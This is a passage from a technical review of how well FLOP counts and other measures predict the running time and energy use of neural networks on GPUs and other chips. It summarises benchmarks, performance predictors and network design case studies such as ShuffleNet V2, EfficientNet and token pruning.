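The predicted time also depends heavily on S_K, the reference grid size, which anyone repeating the work has to choose knowing only that it grows slowly with kernel size. With the parameters fitted on the RTX 4090, changing S_K from 1 to 9 multiplies the predicted time on a 10×10 grid by six. The 150-channel layer with the 19×19 kernel took 0.69 milliseconds, but an S_K of 1 predicts 0.08 milliseconds if the constant applies to multiply-adds and 0.15 if it applies to single FLOPs. Matching the measurement would require an S_K of about 22 or 11, respectively. Neither value seems consistent with slow growth, but too small an S_K would make the predictions for large kernels too short, as they were in experiment B.

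Because of these doubts, the replication shows more about how hard the formula is to apply than about the formula itself. Barba Roque and Cruz followed the published description as closely as they could, but their formula often did worse than guessing the average. They say one of their assumptions might have spoiled the fit. Another user with a new GPU and only the 2021 paper would have to make the same choices.

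Running the new regression on the timings that Asperti and colleagues released would help to separate the explanations. If it gave values close to the original β and γ, the procedure would be sound, and the newer card or its software would be the likely cause of the failure. If it didn't, the regression itself would be suspect. Barba Roque and Cruz have published their complete code and data, so this test needs no new measurements, although the released timings may not be the sample that the 2021 regression used.

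They think that adding terms for input and output channels could improve the formula, but that no formula could cover all the special cases that hardware and libraries create. *perf4sight* supports this view. It tried linear regression on small GPUs and dropped it because it performed poorly, even though its method accounts for channels and the three algorithms that cuDNN might choose.

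## Do other measures predict time and energy better?

α-FLOPs has to be refitted for each new GPU, and the refitted formula still mispredicted most of the running times on the RTX 4090. Other measures need less information about the machine, or much more. Those that need the least use only the network's design. Others add the chip's specifications or measurements taken on it, and the most demanding option is to run the network on the chip.

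### Counting parameters or activations

Like the FLOP count, the number of parameters and the number of activations can be calculated from a network's design alone. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) defines the number of activations as the number of values that a network's convolutional layers output.

A 1×1 layer with w input and w output channels on an r×r grid does w²·r² multiply-adds and has w² weights and w·r² activations. Doubling the channels quadruples the FLOP count and the number of weights but only doubles the activations. Doubling the side of the grid quadruples the FLOP count and the activations but leaves the number of weights unchanged.

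Dollár and colleagues used these differences to test which count predicts time best. They enlarged one image network, EfficientNet-B0, by four recipes that added channels, layers and image resolution in different proportions, and raised the FLOP count up to 100-fold. They timed one training pass through about 1.2 million images on eight Nvidia GPUs. Among networks from a single recipe, FLOP count and time had a correlation of 0.99. Across all four recipes, the correlation with time was 0.81 for FLOPs, 0.56 for parameters and 0.99 for activations.

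Activations predicted running time less well across different networks. The correlation was 0.95 for enlarged versions of three networks pooled together. Some of the largest networks ran more slowly than expected from their activations because the arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

Activations probably track time because the GPU has to write each layer's outputs to main memory and read them back for the next layer. Dollár and colleagues always used the largest batch that fitted in memory, so the shared weights made up only a small part of the memory traffic. For a single input the weights can make up nearly all of it, as in the four 1×1 layers that Asperti and colleagues timed on the T2000:

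| Positions (S) | Weights | Activations | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163.8 million | 12,800 | 6.39 ms |
| 2 | 81.9 million | 25,600 | 3.22 ms |
| 4 | 41.0 million | 25,600 | 1.63 ms |
| 16 | 10.2 million | 51,200 | 0.45 ms |

Here the activations quadruple while the time falls to one fourteenth, and the number of weights, the worst predictor in the 2021 test, closely tracks the time. Adding up the sizes of all inputs, weights and outputs, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, would account for both cases if the total includes the whole batch. This total still depends a little on software, because it shrinks when a compiler fuses several operations into one.

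In a larger, newer test, activations predicted time barely better than FLOPs. Nguyen and Pan (2026), in *CARB*, ran 13,419 variants of ResNet on an RTX 5090, with batches of 1 to 256 images. The correlation with time was 0.89 for FLOPs, 0.90 for activations and 0.33 for parameters. Such correlations depend heavily on the largest and slowest runs in the sample, where arithmetic is more likely to be the bottleneck.

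A high correlation also doesn't give a time in milliseconds. That requires knowing how long the chip takes per activation, which varies between chips. Nguyen and Pan repeated their runs on an RTX 3080, and a straight-line fit put its times at roughly twice those of the 5090. The networks ranked in much the same order on both cards. So a count from the design alone may be good enough to rank similar networks on similar GPUs, but no single count can equal the running time on both cards.

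### Adding the chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth

A crude way to predict a network's running time on one GPU is to time it on another and scale the result by the ratio of the two cards' peak FLOP/s. *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports errors of 42.5 to 64.9 percent when scaling from Nvidia's T4 to other GPUs for DCGAN, a network that generates images. Errors here are the gap between predicted and measured time as a share of the measured time. *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis, 2026) reports an average error of 52 percent for the same scaling from an RTX 5090 to 21 consumer GPUs.

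The same rule ranked the GPUs well. For a given network, the order it predicted had an average rank correlation of 0.960 with the measured order, compared with 0.961 for a far more accurate method that the group developed. Peak speed may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which of several consumer cards is fastest.

The roofline model also accounts for memory bandwidth, and its error is lower. *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan, 2024) applied it to six language models on eight Nvidia GPUs and found an average error of 31 percent for running the models and 32 percent for training them. *TileSight* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found an error of 34 percent for 703 matrix multiplications on four Nvidia GPUs, three of which Lee and colleagues had not tested. Because the roofline model gives the shortest possible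 time, most of this error should be underestimation. If a prediction is 31 percent too low, the real time is about 45 percent longer than predicted.

Lee and colleagues ran batches of small matrix multiplications, 512×64 by 64×512, on an H100. Each product has its own two matrices, so the operational intensity is about 26 operations per byte with 32-bit numbers, whatever the batch size. The H100's machine balance in that format is about 20, so the roofline predicts peak speed for every batch. The chip reached 53 percent of its peak with 32 products and 86 percent with 512. They attribute the missing time to a lack of threads. A GPU hides delays by switching to other threads while some wait for data, and a small job does not supply enough of them.

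The order of the work also matters. Two programs with the same number of operations and bytes get the same roofline estimate, but Mo and colleagues point out that one may reuse cached data much better than the other.

### Tables and fitted predictors

Measurements on the chip can capture these effects. In the simplest method, engineers build a lookup table by timing every layer that a family of networks can contain, then add up the entries for a particular network. According to Zhang and colleagues, such a table works for only one device and one family, takes a lot of time to maintain, and is imprecise because a network's running time is not the sum of its layers' separate times.

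nn-Meter (2021), a tool for phones and other small devices, times finer units, the operations that the device really executes after its software has merged some of them. *MAPLE-Edge* (2022), which presents a competing predictor, puts the measuring time at 1 to 4.4 days. Shen et al. (2023), in *Towards A Flexible Accuracy-Oriented Deep Learning Module Inference Latency Prediction Framework*, add that nn-Meter handles only single inputs and loses a lot of accuracy when the load on the device changes.

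Yu, Gao and their colleagues wanted to predict times on a GPU that the user doesn't have. Their tool, Habitat, first times every operation of a training step on a GPU that the user does have. For operations that run the same program on both GPUs, it converts the time with

new time = old time × (B_old ÷ B_new)^γ × (P_old ÷ P_new)^(1−γ)

B is the memory bandwidth. P represents arithmetic speed and is the number of thread blocks the GPU can run at once times its clock frequency. The exponent γ comes from the roofline model. It is near 1 for an operation limited mostly by memory bandwidth, 0.5 at the ridge point, and close to 0 for one that does a lot of arithmetic per byte. With γ = 1, a GPU with twice the bandwidth takes half the time, and its arithmetic speed makes no difference.

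Convolutions and matrix multiplications often run different programs on different GPUs, so Habitat uses small neural networks for them, trained on 91,000 to 156,000 layer shapes per type of operation, each timed on six GPUs. In tests on five networks and all pairs of the six GPUs, Habitat's average error was 11.8 percent. Its errors on single operations were larger, 18 percent for those handled by the neural networks and 30 percent for the others, but they partly cancelled out in the sum. The tests did not include an unfamiliar chip, because all six GPUs had supplied training data.

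Lee and colleagues built NeuSight for unfamiliar chips. It starts from the roofline speed and multiplies it by a predicted utilisation:

utilisation = a − b ÷ (number of waves)

GPU libraries cut a large matrix multiplication into tiles, which the chip processes in waves. As the number of waves grows, utilisation approaches a ceiling, a. A neural network predicts a and a second parameter, b, both between 0 and 1, from the shape of the operation and the chip's specifications. Because utilisation can't exceed 1, the predicted speed can never exceed the roofline, even on a chip the network wasn't trained on.

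Lee and colleagues trained their predictor on five Nvidia GPUs and tested it on these and three others, including the H100. The average error was 9.7 percent for running models and 7.3 percent for training them. On the three new GPUs, the average was 8.1 percent and the maximum 28.2 percent. Habitat, retrained on their data, had an average error of 724 percent on the new GPUs. Its neural networks predict the time directly, with no physical limits to keep the predictions in a realistic range.

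A test on AMD chips gave errors of 8.8 and 15.7 percent. The group trained on the MI100 and MI210 and tested on one half of an MI250. The test was less demanding because that half has the same listed speed, bandwidth and cache as the MI210.

### How the predictors did in other people's tests

Each of these tools did best in its own developers' tests. Mo and colleagues retrained NeuSight on 16-bit matrix multiplications from six GPUs, including the A100. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods on the A100, but its average error over four GPUs was 33 percent, about the same as the plain roofline's. PipeWeave, which also combines a formula with a trained component, had an error of 22 percent.

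Geimer and colleagues compared Habitat and NeuSight on 51 image networks. They first rescaled Habitat's output to match times measured on their own GPU, which removed most of its error.

| Method | Error in its developers' tests | Error in tests by others |
|---|---|---|
| Roofline | – | 31–32% (Lee and colleagues), 34% (Mo and colleagues) |
| Habitat | 12% | 221% for running models, retrained (Lee and colleagues); 25% (Geimer and colleagues) |
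| NeuSight | 7–10% | 33%, retrained (Mo and colleagues); 45% (Geimer and colleagues) |
| TileSight | 12% | – |

The tests used different networks and chips, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. NeuSight probably did worse on image networks than it could have, because it has no trained component for convolutions. It treats unfamiliar operations as limited by memory alone, which is wrong for many convolutions. The roofline's error hardly changes between tests, presumably because it has no fitted parameters that could suit one set of chips better than another.

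TileSight, a method developed by Mo and colleagues, simulates how a GPU loads and multiplies tiles, including how much these steps overlap and how often the data is already in the cache. It uses no machine learning. Its error was 12 percent on the Nvidia GPUs and 23 percent on an AMD GPU, where the roofline's error was 39 percent. It needs more detail than a roofline. The user has to describe how the program divides its work into tiles and run a few minutes of calibration tests on each new type of GPU. It can also be too optimistic. For one very deep matrix multiplication on an H200, it predicted that the chip would find 82 percent of the data in its cache, but the chip found only 43 percent.

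Trained predictors can fail completely on inputs outside the range of their training data. Mo and colleagues used PipeWeave to predict how fast language models generate text on B200 GPUs. In three large-batch cases, the amount of text exceeded anything in PipeWeave's training data, and it predicted zero utilisation, which caused a division by zero.

Some recent tools predict time only for the chip on which the measurements were taken. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) describes one for neural processing units, chips built specially for neural networks, that needs only two measurements for each range of input sizes. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) criticises predictors such as NeuSight for estimating only how long the calculation takes, when a user of a busy service also waits while requests queue and while the server groups them into batches.

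### Running the network

The alternative to predicting the time is to run the network and measure it. Geimer and colleagues ran the real program, but on a different chip from the one whose speed they wanted to predict. They made an RTX 5090 resemble a weaker card by limiting the share of its cores that a program could use and lowering its clock frequency to match the weaker card's specifications, then timed the network on it. The average error was 14 percent over 21 consumer GPUs, and the prediction required no measurements on those cards.

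The predictions could have been much more accurate with the right settings. For each network and card, the best combination of core share and clock frequency reproduced the measured time to within 0.5 percent on average, but finding that combination requires already knowing the measured time. The best settings also differed between networks, which suggests that one adjustment per card is not enough. The method does not change the stronger card's memory bandwidth or cache size. Predictions from a second host, an RTX 4070 SUPER, differed from the first host's by 13 percent on average.

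Timing the network on the chip itself avoids all of this, but the result applies to one combination of chip, software, batch size and network. Timings can differ even between two cards of the same model. Geimer and colleagues rented their consumer GPUs from private owners and accepted only cards with a power limit between 95 and 110 percent of the factory setting. They reported the fastest of ten timings, with random data already on the GPU. This is sensible for comparing chips, but a real training run would take longer because it has to load data.

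These results make a universal corrected count unlikely. To get within about 15 percent, a method needs information about the particular chip, and often about its software too. Refitting can take a few minutes, as with TileSight's calibration, or days, as with nn-Meter. α-FLOPs also needs refitting, and its predictions on the RTX 4090 were still often too low by half or more. The roofline estimate needs no fitting, and its errors in the tests above were smaller, although Barba Roque and Cruz did not test it on the same layers.

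### Time as a stand-in for energy

Asperti and colleagues proposed α-FLOPs for Green AI, where the main concern is energy use, but they measured only running time. A GPU's energy use is its average power multiplied by its running time, so time can serve as a proxy for energy if the power stays about the same.

Several studies found that it does. *HoliBench* (2026) measured language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on four devices, from small boards to servers. On each device, energy rose in a straight line with time. *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between the two. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) fitted a formula for one computer with several GPUs:

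energy in watt-hours ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds

In more familiar units, the machine drew about 360 watts plus 324 watts for each GPU in use, whichever model was running.

Nguyen and Pan got a different result. They locked the GPU's clock frequencies, so the card could not save power by slowing down, and recorded time and energy over 100 runs of each network. Dividing the median energy by the median time gives the approximate power. The table covers the simpler of their two types of ResNet on the RTX 5090.

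| What increased | Time | Energy | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, 8 to 152 layers | 11.6× | 13.8× | 67 to 79 W |
| Width, 0.1 to 4 times the standard | 3.6× | 7.3× | 59 to 119 W |
| Batch size, 1 to 256 | 5.1× | 15.9× | 58 to 181 W |

Extra layers keep the GPU running for longer at nearly the same power, so time is a good guide to energy. Larger batches and wider layers make the GPU draw more power. In the most extreme comparison, networks that kept the GPU busy with large batches used 35 times as much energy as lightly loaded ones but took only 11 times as long.

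This may explain why the studies disagree. The straight lines came from cases where the load on the device was probably similar from run to run. A language model of any size that writes one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and *HoliBench* attributes the steady power to the memory system. Models that differ greatly in size also have very different running times, so the correlation can be high even when power varies considerably.

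Converting time into energy also requires a different factor for each chip. In Nguyen and Pan's data, the RTX 3080 took about 2.1 times as long as the RTX 5090 but used about 1.6 times as much energy.

### When time falls and energy rises

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models that generate text, images or video in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. They separate static power, which a chip draws even when idle, from dynamic power, which depends on how active its arithmetic and memory circuits are. A GPU waiting for data therefore still uses energy without producing results. For models that also take video as input, the CPU sometimes could not prepare the video fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Partly for that reason, these inputs used 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token as text alone.

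Some changes shorten the time but raise the energy. When Chung and colleagues spread a model over more B200s without changing the batch size, the energy per token rose in every case, while the time between tokens fell in 81 percent of cases. The GPUs had to exchange data, and each had less work to do. For batches of 17 to 64 requests, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only 6.

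With larger batches, each user waited longer for the next token, but energy per token could fall by a factor of three to five, so the wait for an answer is a poor guide to energy use when batch size changes. GPU time per item is a better guide, but it overstates the energy savings. In the table above, going from a batch of 1 to 256 images cut the time per image about fiftyfold but the energy per image only about sixteenfold, because the GPU drew three times as much power.

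Clock frequency also affects time and energy differently. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which dynamic power is proportional to the frequency and to the square of the voltage. A program that needs a fixed number of clock cycles takes twice as long at half the frequency, so the frequency cancels out of its dynamic energy, which then depends on the voltage. Chips can run at a lower voltage when the clock is slower, so a slower run can use less dynamic energy, but it draws static power for longer. Whether it uses less energy in total depends on the chip and the program.

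### Does the FLOP count track energy?

The split between static and dynamic power suggests a simple formula for the energy of a calculation:

energy = static power × time + energy per operation × FLOP count + energy per byte × bytes moved

The FLOP count appears directly in the second term, so it is more closely tied to energy than to time. A GPU takes about as long to do a thousand multiplications at once as to do one, but it has to power the circuits for all thousand. Barba Roque and Cruz say that parallel multiplications can take as much time and energy as a single one, but this is true only of the time and the static part of the energy.

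The same reasoning applies to the four 1×1 layers on the T2000. All four do the same arithmetic, but the sixteen-position layer does it in a fourteenth of the time and reads data from memory at about the same rate. The card should therefore draw more power during that layer, and the gap in energy should be smaller than the fourteenfold gap in time. How much smaller depends on the energy per operation and per byte, which would have to be measured. α-FLOPs corrects only the time, so at best it supplies the first term.

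Nguyen and Pan's measurements are consistent with this. Across all their networks, the FLOP count correlated slightly better with energy (0.91) than with time (0.89). But the energy per operation fell by a factor of 5.9 between batches of 1 to 4 images and batches of 17 to 64, then stayed roughly level. Static power and memory traffic dominate energy use in small batches, and the FLOP count includes neither. The count predicts energy much better once the batch is large enough to keep the chip busy.

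For the same network, 32-bit arithmetic still used up to 1.37 times as much energy per operation as 16-bit arithmetic, although the FLOP count was identical. Among ResNets of the more complex type, energy per operation was 45 percent higher with 200 layers than with 152. Nguyen and Pan therefore trained a separate model for each GPU to predict energy, time and memory use together. These models explained about 99 percent of the variation, but only within the ResNet family.

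Researchers have started to predict power and time separately. *WattGPU* (2026) predicts the average power draw and time per token of language models on GPUs for which it has no measurements. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) instead runs a model in many configurations, measures the time and energy of each, and recommends the one that uses the least energy within the user's time limit.

Measured energy also depends on the settings used. Chung and colleagues criticise the AI Energy Score, a rating by the AI company Hugging Face, because it always uses a batch size of 1. This leaves the GPU mostly idle and makes the measured energy per answer much higher than in a busy service. Their own figures cover only the GPUs, which account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power use.

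## What goes wrong when networks are compared by FLOP count?

Networks with higher FLOP counts often run faster than networks with lower ones. In *ShuffleNet V2* (2018), Ma, Zhang and colleagues timed more than thirty image networks on a desktop GPU (Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti) and a phone processor (the Snapdragon 810). MobileNet v1 needs 569 million multiply-adds per image, about twelve times as many as IGCV2-0.25, which needs 46 million. On the GPU, MobileNet v1 was still 35 percent faster, processing 247 batches of eight images per second against 183. On the phone processor, IGCV2-0.25 was almost five times as fast as MobileNet v1.

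Networks with similar counts also differed widely in speed:

| Network | Multiply-adds | Classification error | GPU, batches per second | Phone processor, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 569 million | 29.4% | 247 | 6.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 591 million | 25.1% | 217 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet v2 | 587 million | 26.7% | 137 | 5.4 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 524 million | 26.3% | 133 | 6.4 |
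| IGCV2-1.0 | 564 million | 29.3% | 81 | 4.9 |

The networks' FLOP counts are within 13 percent of one another, but their speeds differ by up to a factor of three on the GPU and 1.4 on the phone.

Ma and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one feature of a small test network at a time and adjusting its width to keep the FLOP count constant. Splitting the channels of each layer into eight groups cut the network's speed on a GPU to about a quarter. Replacing one convolution with four smaller ones in sequence cut it to less than a third. Removing the activation functions and the additions that carry a block's input past its layers made the network run 15 to 24 percent faster on the GPU, though these operations hardly add to the count.

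### Equal channels and memory access

The best-known result in *ShuffleNet V2* concerns 1×1 convolutions, which do most of the arithmetic in networks for phones. A layer on a grid of h×w positions, with c₁ input and c₂ output channels, needs

B = h·w·c₁·c₂

multiply-adds. If every number moves between memory and the arithmetic units once, the layer moves

M = h·w·(c₁ + c₂) + c₁·c₂

numbers, namely the inputs and outputs plus the weights. Fixing the count B on a given grid also fixes the product c₁·c₂, so M can vary only through the sum c₁ + c₂. Since (c₁ + c₂)² = (c₁ − c₂)² + 4·c₁·c₂, the sum is smallest when the two are equal. The least possible traffic is then

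M = 2·√(h·w·B) + B ÷ (h·w)

The group tested this with ten blocks, each with one convolution from c₁ to c₂ channels and another from c₂ back to c₁. On a 56×56 grid, which has 3,136 positions, a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels moves 3,136 × 256 = 802,816 input and output values plus 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, a total of 819,200 numbers. The formula gives the other values in the third column.

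| Channels c₁, c₂ | Multiply-adds per layer | Numbers moved per layer | GPU, batches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 128 | 51.4 million | 819,000 | 1,480 |
| 90, 180 | 50.8 million | 863,000 | 1,296 |
| 52, 312 | 50.9 million | 1,158,000 | 876 |
| 36, 432 | 48.8 million | 1,483,000 | 748 |

The most lopsided layer needs 5 percent fewer multiply-adds than the balanced one but moves 81 percent more numbers, and the network built from it took twice as long to run on the GPU. On the phone processor, the same change in proportions lowered the speed by only a quarter, probably because arithmetic is slower there and takes up more of the time. The effect on the GPU was also smaller in wider layers, which do more arithmetic for each number they move.

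Ma and colleagues used these findings to design ShuffleNet v2. In each block, half the channels pass through unchanged and the other half go through three convolutions of equal width. At the largest size in the first table, it was 58 percent faster on the GPU than MobileNet v2 and 63 percent faster than ShuffleNet v1. MobileNet v1 was even faster but less accurate.

### EfficientNet against faster networks with higher counts

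A year later, *EfficientNet* (2019) introduced a family of image networks whose smallest member, B0, came from an automated search. The search gave each candidate network the score

accuracy × (count ÷ target)^−0.07

with a target of 400 million multiply-adds. Halving the count multiplies the score by 2^0.07, or about 1.05, so a network with 74.3 percent accuracy ties with one that has 78 percent accuracy and twice the count. The designers used the count because they were "not targeting any specific hardware device", and running time did not affect the score.

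EfficientNet-B0 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, but it ran slightly slower when *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) timed both on an Nvidia P40 GPU with batches of 64. B0, with 0.39 billion multiply-adds, processed 510 images per second, and ResNet-50, with 4.1 billion, processed 536. *TResNet* (2020), which presents a ResNet variant tuned for GPUs, also reports that newer networks with lower FLOP counts than ResNet-50 did not run faster on GPUs.

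The comparison is clearer at equal accuracy. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) retrained and rescaled the ResNet design and compared it with the larger EfficientNets.

| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| FLOP count | 69 billion | 38 billion |
| Weights | 164 million | 43 million |
| Training step on eight TPU v3 cores | 1.1 s | 3.0 s |
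| Time on a V100 GPU | 4.7 s | 15.7 s |
| Memory on the TPU | 7.3 GB | 16.6 GB |

ResNet-RS needs 1.8 times as many operations as EfficientNet but runs 2.7 times as fast on the TPU and 3.3 times as fast on the GPU. It therefore performs about five times as many operations per second on the TPU and six times as many on the GPU. The published count for EfficientNet-B6 is 38 billion in this comparison and 19 billion in the P40 comparison, presumably because one counts a multiply-add as two operations and the other counts it as one.

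EfficientNet-B6 runs slower than its FLOP count suggests, partly because it takes large images. Its images are 528 pixels wide and ResNet-RS-350's are 256, so B6 has about four times as many positions to read and write. Bello and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to EfficientNet's depthwise convolutions, which move a lot of data for each operation.

### Why depthwise convolution saves so little time

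An ordinary K×K convolution with C input channels and C output channels uses K²·C² multiply-adds per position. A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each channel and uses only K²·C. It doesn't mix the channels, so designers follow it with a 1×1 convolution, which uses another C².

With a 3×3 kernel and 128 input and output channels, an ordinary convolution needs 147,456 multiply-adds per position. A depthwise layer followed by a 1×1 layer needs 1,152 + 16,384 = 17,536, or 8.4 times fewer. But each of the three layers reads 128 numbers and writes 128 at every position, so the pair moves twice as much data as the single layer it replaces.

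*On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin, 2024) gives formulas for the operational intensity of such layers in large batches, where the weights are a negligible part of the traffic. With 16-bit numbers and equal input and output channels, the intensity is K²·C ÷ 2 operations per byte for an ordinary convolution, C ÷ 2 for a 1×1 convolution and K² ÷ 2 for a depthwise one. The layers in the example have intensities of 576, 64 and 4.5. Adding channels doesn't raise the depthwise layer's intensity, because its formula doesn't include C.

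A roofline estimate shows how much time the lower count should save. On Nvidia's A100, which has a machine balance of 200 operations per byte, arithmetic limits the speed of the ordinary layer and memory bandwidth limits the other two. The ordinary layer takes 0.95 nanoseconds per position, and the other two take 0.33 each, for a total of 0.66.

| Chip | Machine balance | Reduction in count | Estimated speed-up |
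|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro T2000 (32-bit numbers) | 27 | 8.4× | 4.9× |
| A100 | 200 | 8.4× | 1.4× |
| TPU v5e | 240 | 8.4× | 1.2× |
| H100 | 298 | 8.4× | none |

On a chip with a low machine balance, the reduction in arithmetic shortens the running time, but on the H100 the pair of layers would be slightly slower than the ordinary convolution. These estimates assume that the software runs one layer at a time and writes each result to main memory, as common libraries usually do when the data do not fit in the cache.

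TPUs have a further problem with depthwise layers. According to *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), a 3×3 depthwise kernel can occupy at most 9 of the 128 positions (7 percent) along one side of a TPU's multiplier grid.

A network with more FLOPs can be faster than one with fewer. Lavin ran EfficientNet on an Nvidia A5000 in batches of 128, and it reached only 5 to 8 percent of the GPU's peak speed. ConvNeXt, a newer network that puts its depthwise layers where there are fewest channels, reached up to 35 percent. At equal accuracy, ConvNeXt needs more FLOPs than EfficientNet, but it was faster because it ran closer to the GPU's peak speed.

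### Raising FLOP/s instead of cutting the count

Chen, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Run, Don't Walk*, start from the equation

running time = FLOP count ÷ achieved FLOP/s

and argue that designers had worked on the count and neglected the speed. The equation is true by definition, since achieved FLOP/s is the count divided by the time. It can't explain why a network is slow, and a high FLOP/s is no virtue by itself, because ordinary convolutions reach the highest FLOP/s of all and still take longest.

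The group proposes the partial convolution, which applies an ordinary convolution to a quarter of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. Compared with an ordinary convolution on all the channels, the partial convolution does a sixteenth of the arithmetic and moves a quarter of the data, so its operational intensity is four times lower. In the 128-channel example, it would be 144 operations per byte, against 4.5 for the depthwise layer.

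To test the idea, Chen and colleagues timed stacks of ten identical layers on an RTX 2080 Ti. These are the results for 96 channels on a 56×56 grid:

| Layer (3×3 kernel) | Multiply-adds for ten layers | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,601 million | 3,010 |
| Partial | 162 million | 9,215 |
| Depthwise | 27 million | 11,940 |

The depthwise stack does 1/96 of the arithmetic of the ordinary one but is only four times as fast. The partial stack does six times the arithmetic of the depthwise stack in 30 percent more time. Designers usually widen a network when they switch to depthwise layers, to recover lost accuracy, and the extra channels add memory traffic.

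FasterNet, a family of networks built from partial convolutions, compares well with others of similar accuracy. In the tests, the GPU processed batches of 32 images, while the two other processors ran one image at a time on a single thread.

| Network | Multiply-adds | Accuracy | RTX 2080 Ti, images per second | Intel desktop processor | ARM processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt-S | 1.26 billion | 79.4% | 1,128 | 39 ms | 743 ms |
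| FasterNet-T2 | 1.91 billion | 78.9% | 1,991 | 34 ms | 497 ms |
| CycleMLP-B1 | 2.10 billion | 79.1% | 865 | 116 ms | 892 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 4.11 billion | 78.8% | 959 | 73 ms | 1,131 ms |

FasterNet-T2 is the fastest on all three chips, although EdgeNeXt-S uses a third fewer FLOPs. CycleMLP-B1 uses half as many FLOPs as ResNet-50 and is faster on the ARM processor, but it is slower on the other two chips.

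Partial convolution accounts for only part of FasterNet's speed. FasterNet also has few normalisation layers, and they are of a type that software can merge into the neighbouring convolution. Replacing them with another common type slowed the smallest FasterNet from 6,807 to 5,515 images per second.

### Which measures disagree, and whom that favours

Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "efficiency misnomer" for the mistake of calling a model efficient based on a single measure. They examined three common measures (parameter count, FLOP count and speed) and, for each pair, found designs that look efficient by one but not the other.

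Parameter count is a poor guide to FLOP count when a network uses its weights more than once or leaves most of them unused for any given token. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as a network with separate layers. The Switch Transformer contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only one of them at a time, so it looks inefficient by parameter count but efficient by FLOP count and speed.

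Setting scattered weights to zero can cut a network's FLOP count by orders of magnitude, but its running time doesn't fall in proportion, because chips process dense blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones. FLOP counts also miss the extra time that deeper networks can take. Of two vision transformers with similar counts, one with 48 layers looked clearly better than one with fewer but wider layers. The advantage disappeared when Dehghani and colleagues plotted accuracy against time per image, because a chip has to run the layers one after another.

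A researcher can make a design look good, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the measure. EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for a given FLOP count or number of parameters, while Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy for a given speed on a V100. The first result is unsurprising, because EfficientNet came from a search that minimised the FLOP count.

Matching two models on one measure can also make a comparison unfair. A language model with L encoder layers and L decoder layers has about as many parameters as a single stack of 2L layers but needs half the arithmetic, so matching parameters puts the encoder-decoder model at a disadvantage. Matching the arithmetic can be just as unfair. One published comparison, which Dehghani and colleagues criticise, did this by shrinking the competing model to 20 million parameters, while the proposed model had 425 million.

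### Token reduction on current hardware

These comparisons date from 2018 to 2024, and many of the networks in them are no longer popular. Vision transformers have the same problem on newer chips. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a token. Each layer processes every remaining token, so discarding or merging tokens partway through lowers the FLOP count of the later layers.

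Trędowicz, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Calibrate to the Clock, Not to FLOPs*, tested published methods for removing tokens on Nvidia's GH200, a data-centre chip that combines a GPU with a CPU. With batches of 32 images, 54 of 66 configurations ran slower than the unmodified network, a small vision transformer called DeiT-S. To remove tokens, the GPU has to compare them, sort them and copy the ones it keeps, and part of that work takes the same time however many tokens it removes.

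The group derives a break-even point from this:

tokens removed > fixed cost ÷ (time saved per token − time to remove one token)

Suppose that removing tokens takes a fixed 100 microseconds plus 2 microseconds per token, and that each removed token saves 10 microseconds in the later layers. Removal then reduces the running time only if the GPU removes at least 13 tokens. Near the end of the network, where few layers remain, each removed token might save only 4 microseconds, and the GPU would have to remove more than 50.

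Their own method, CalToR, measures these costs on the target chip and searches for the best places to remove tokens. As a test, they ran the same search again but let it minimise multiply-adds instead of measured time. This isolates the choice of measure better than a comparison of separately designed networks can. At equal counts, the schedules tuned to time were faster by the following factors on the GH200:

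| Network, from small to large | Batches of 256 | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1.22× | 2.16× |
| DeiT-B | 1.13× | 1.60× |
| MAE ViT-B | 1.09× | 1.45× |
| MAE ViT-L | 1.07× | 1.22× |
| MAE ViT-H | 1.04× | 1.07× |

At a batch size of 32, all 14 DeiT-S schedules tuned by FLOP count ran slower than the unreduced network. Relying on the FLOP count does little harm for the largest network, where the fixed overhead is small compared with the arithmetic.

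Larger models that combine images and text fit this pattern. Removing image tokens speeds them up, but by less than the reduction in FLOPs would suggest.

| Source | Model | Count falls by | Time falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When and What to Prune?* (2026) | OpenVLA, which controls robots | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| *Beyond Attention Scores* (2026) | An image-and-text model | 6.6× | 4.2× |
| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) | LLaVA-1.5 | 6.5× | 2.2× |
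| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* | LLaVA-NeXT | 17× | 2.8× |

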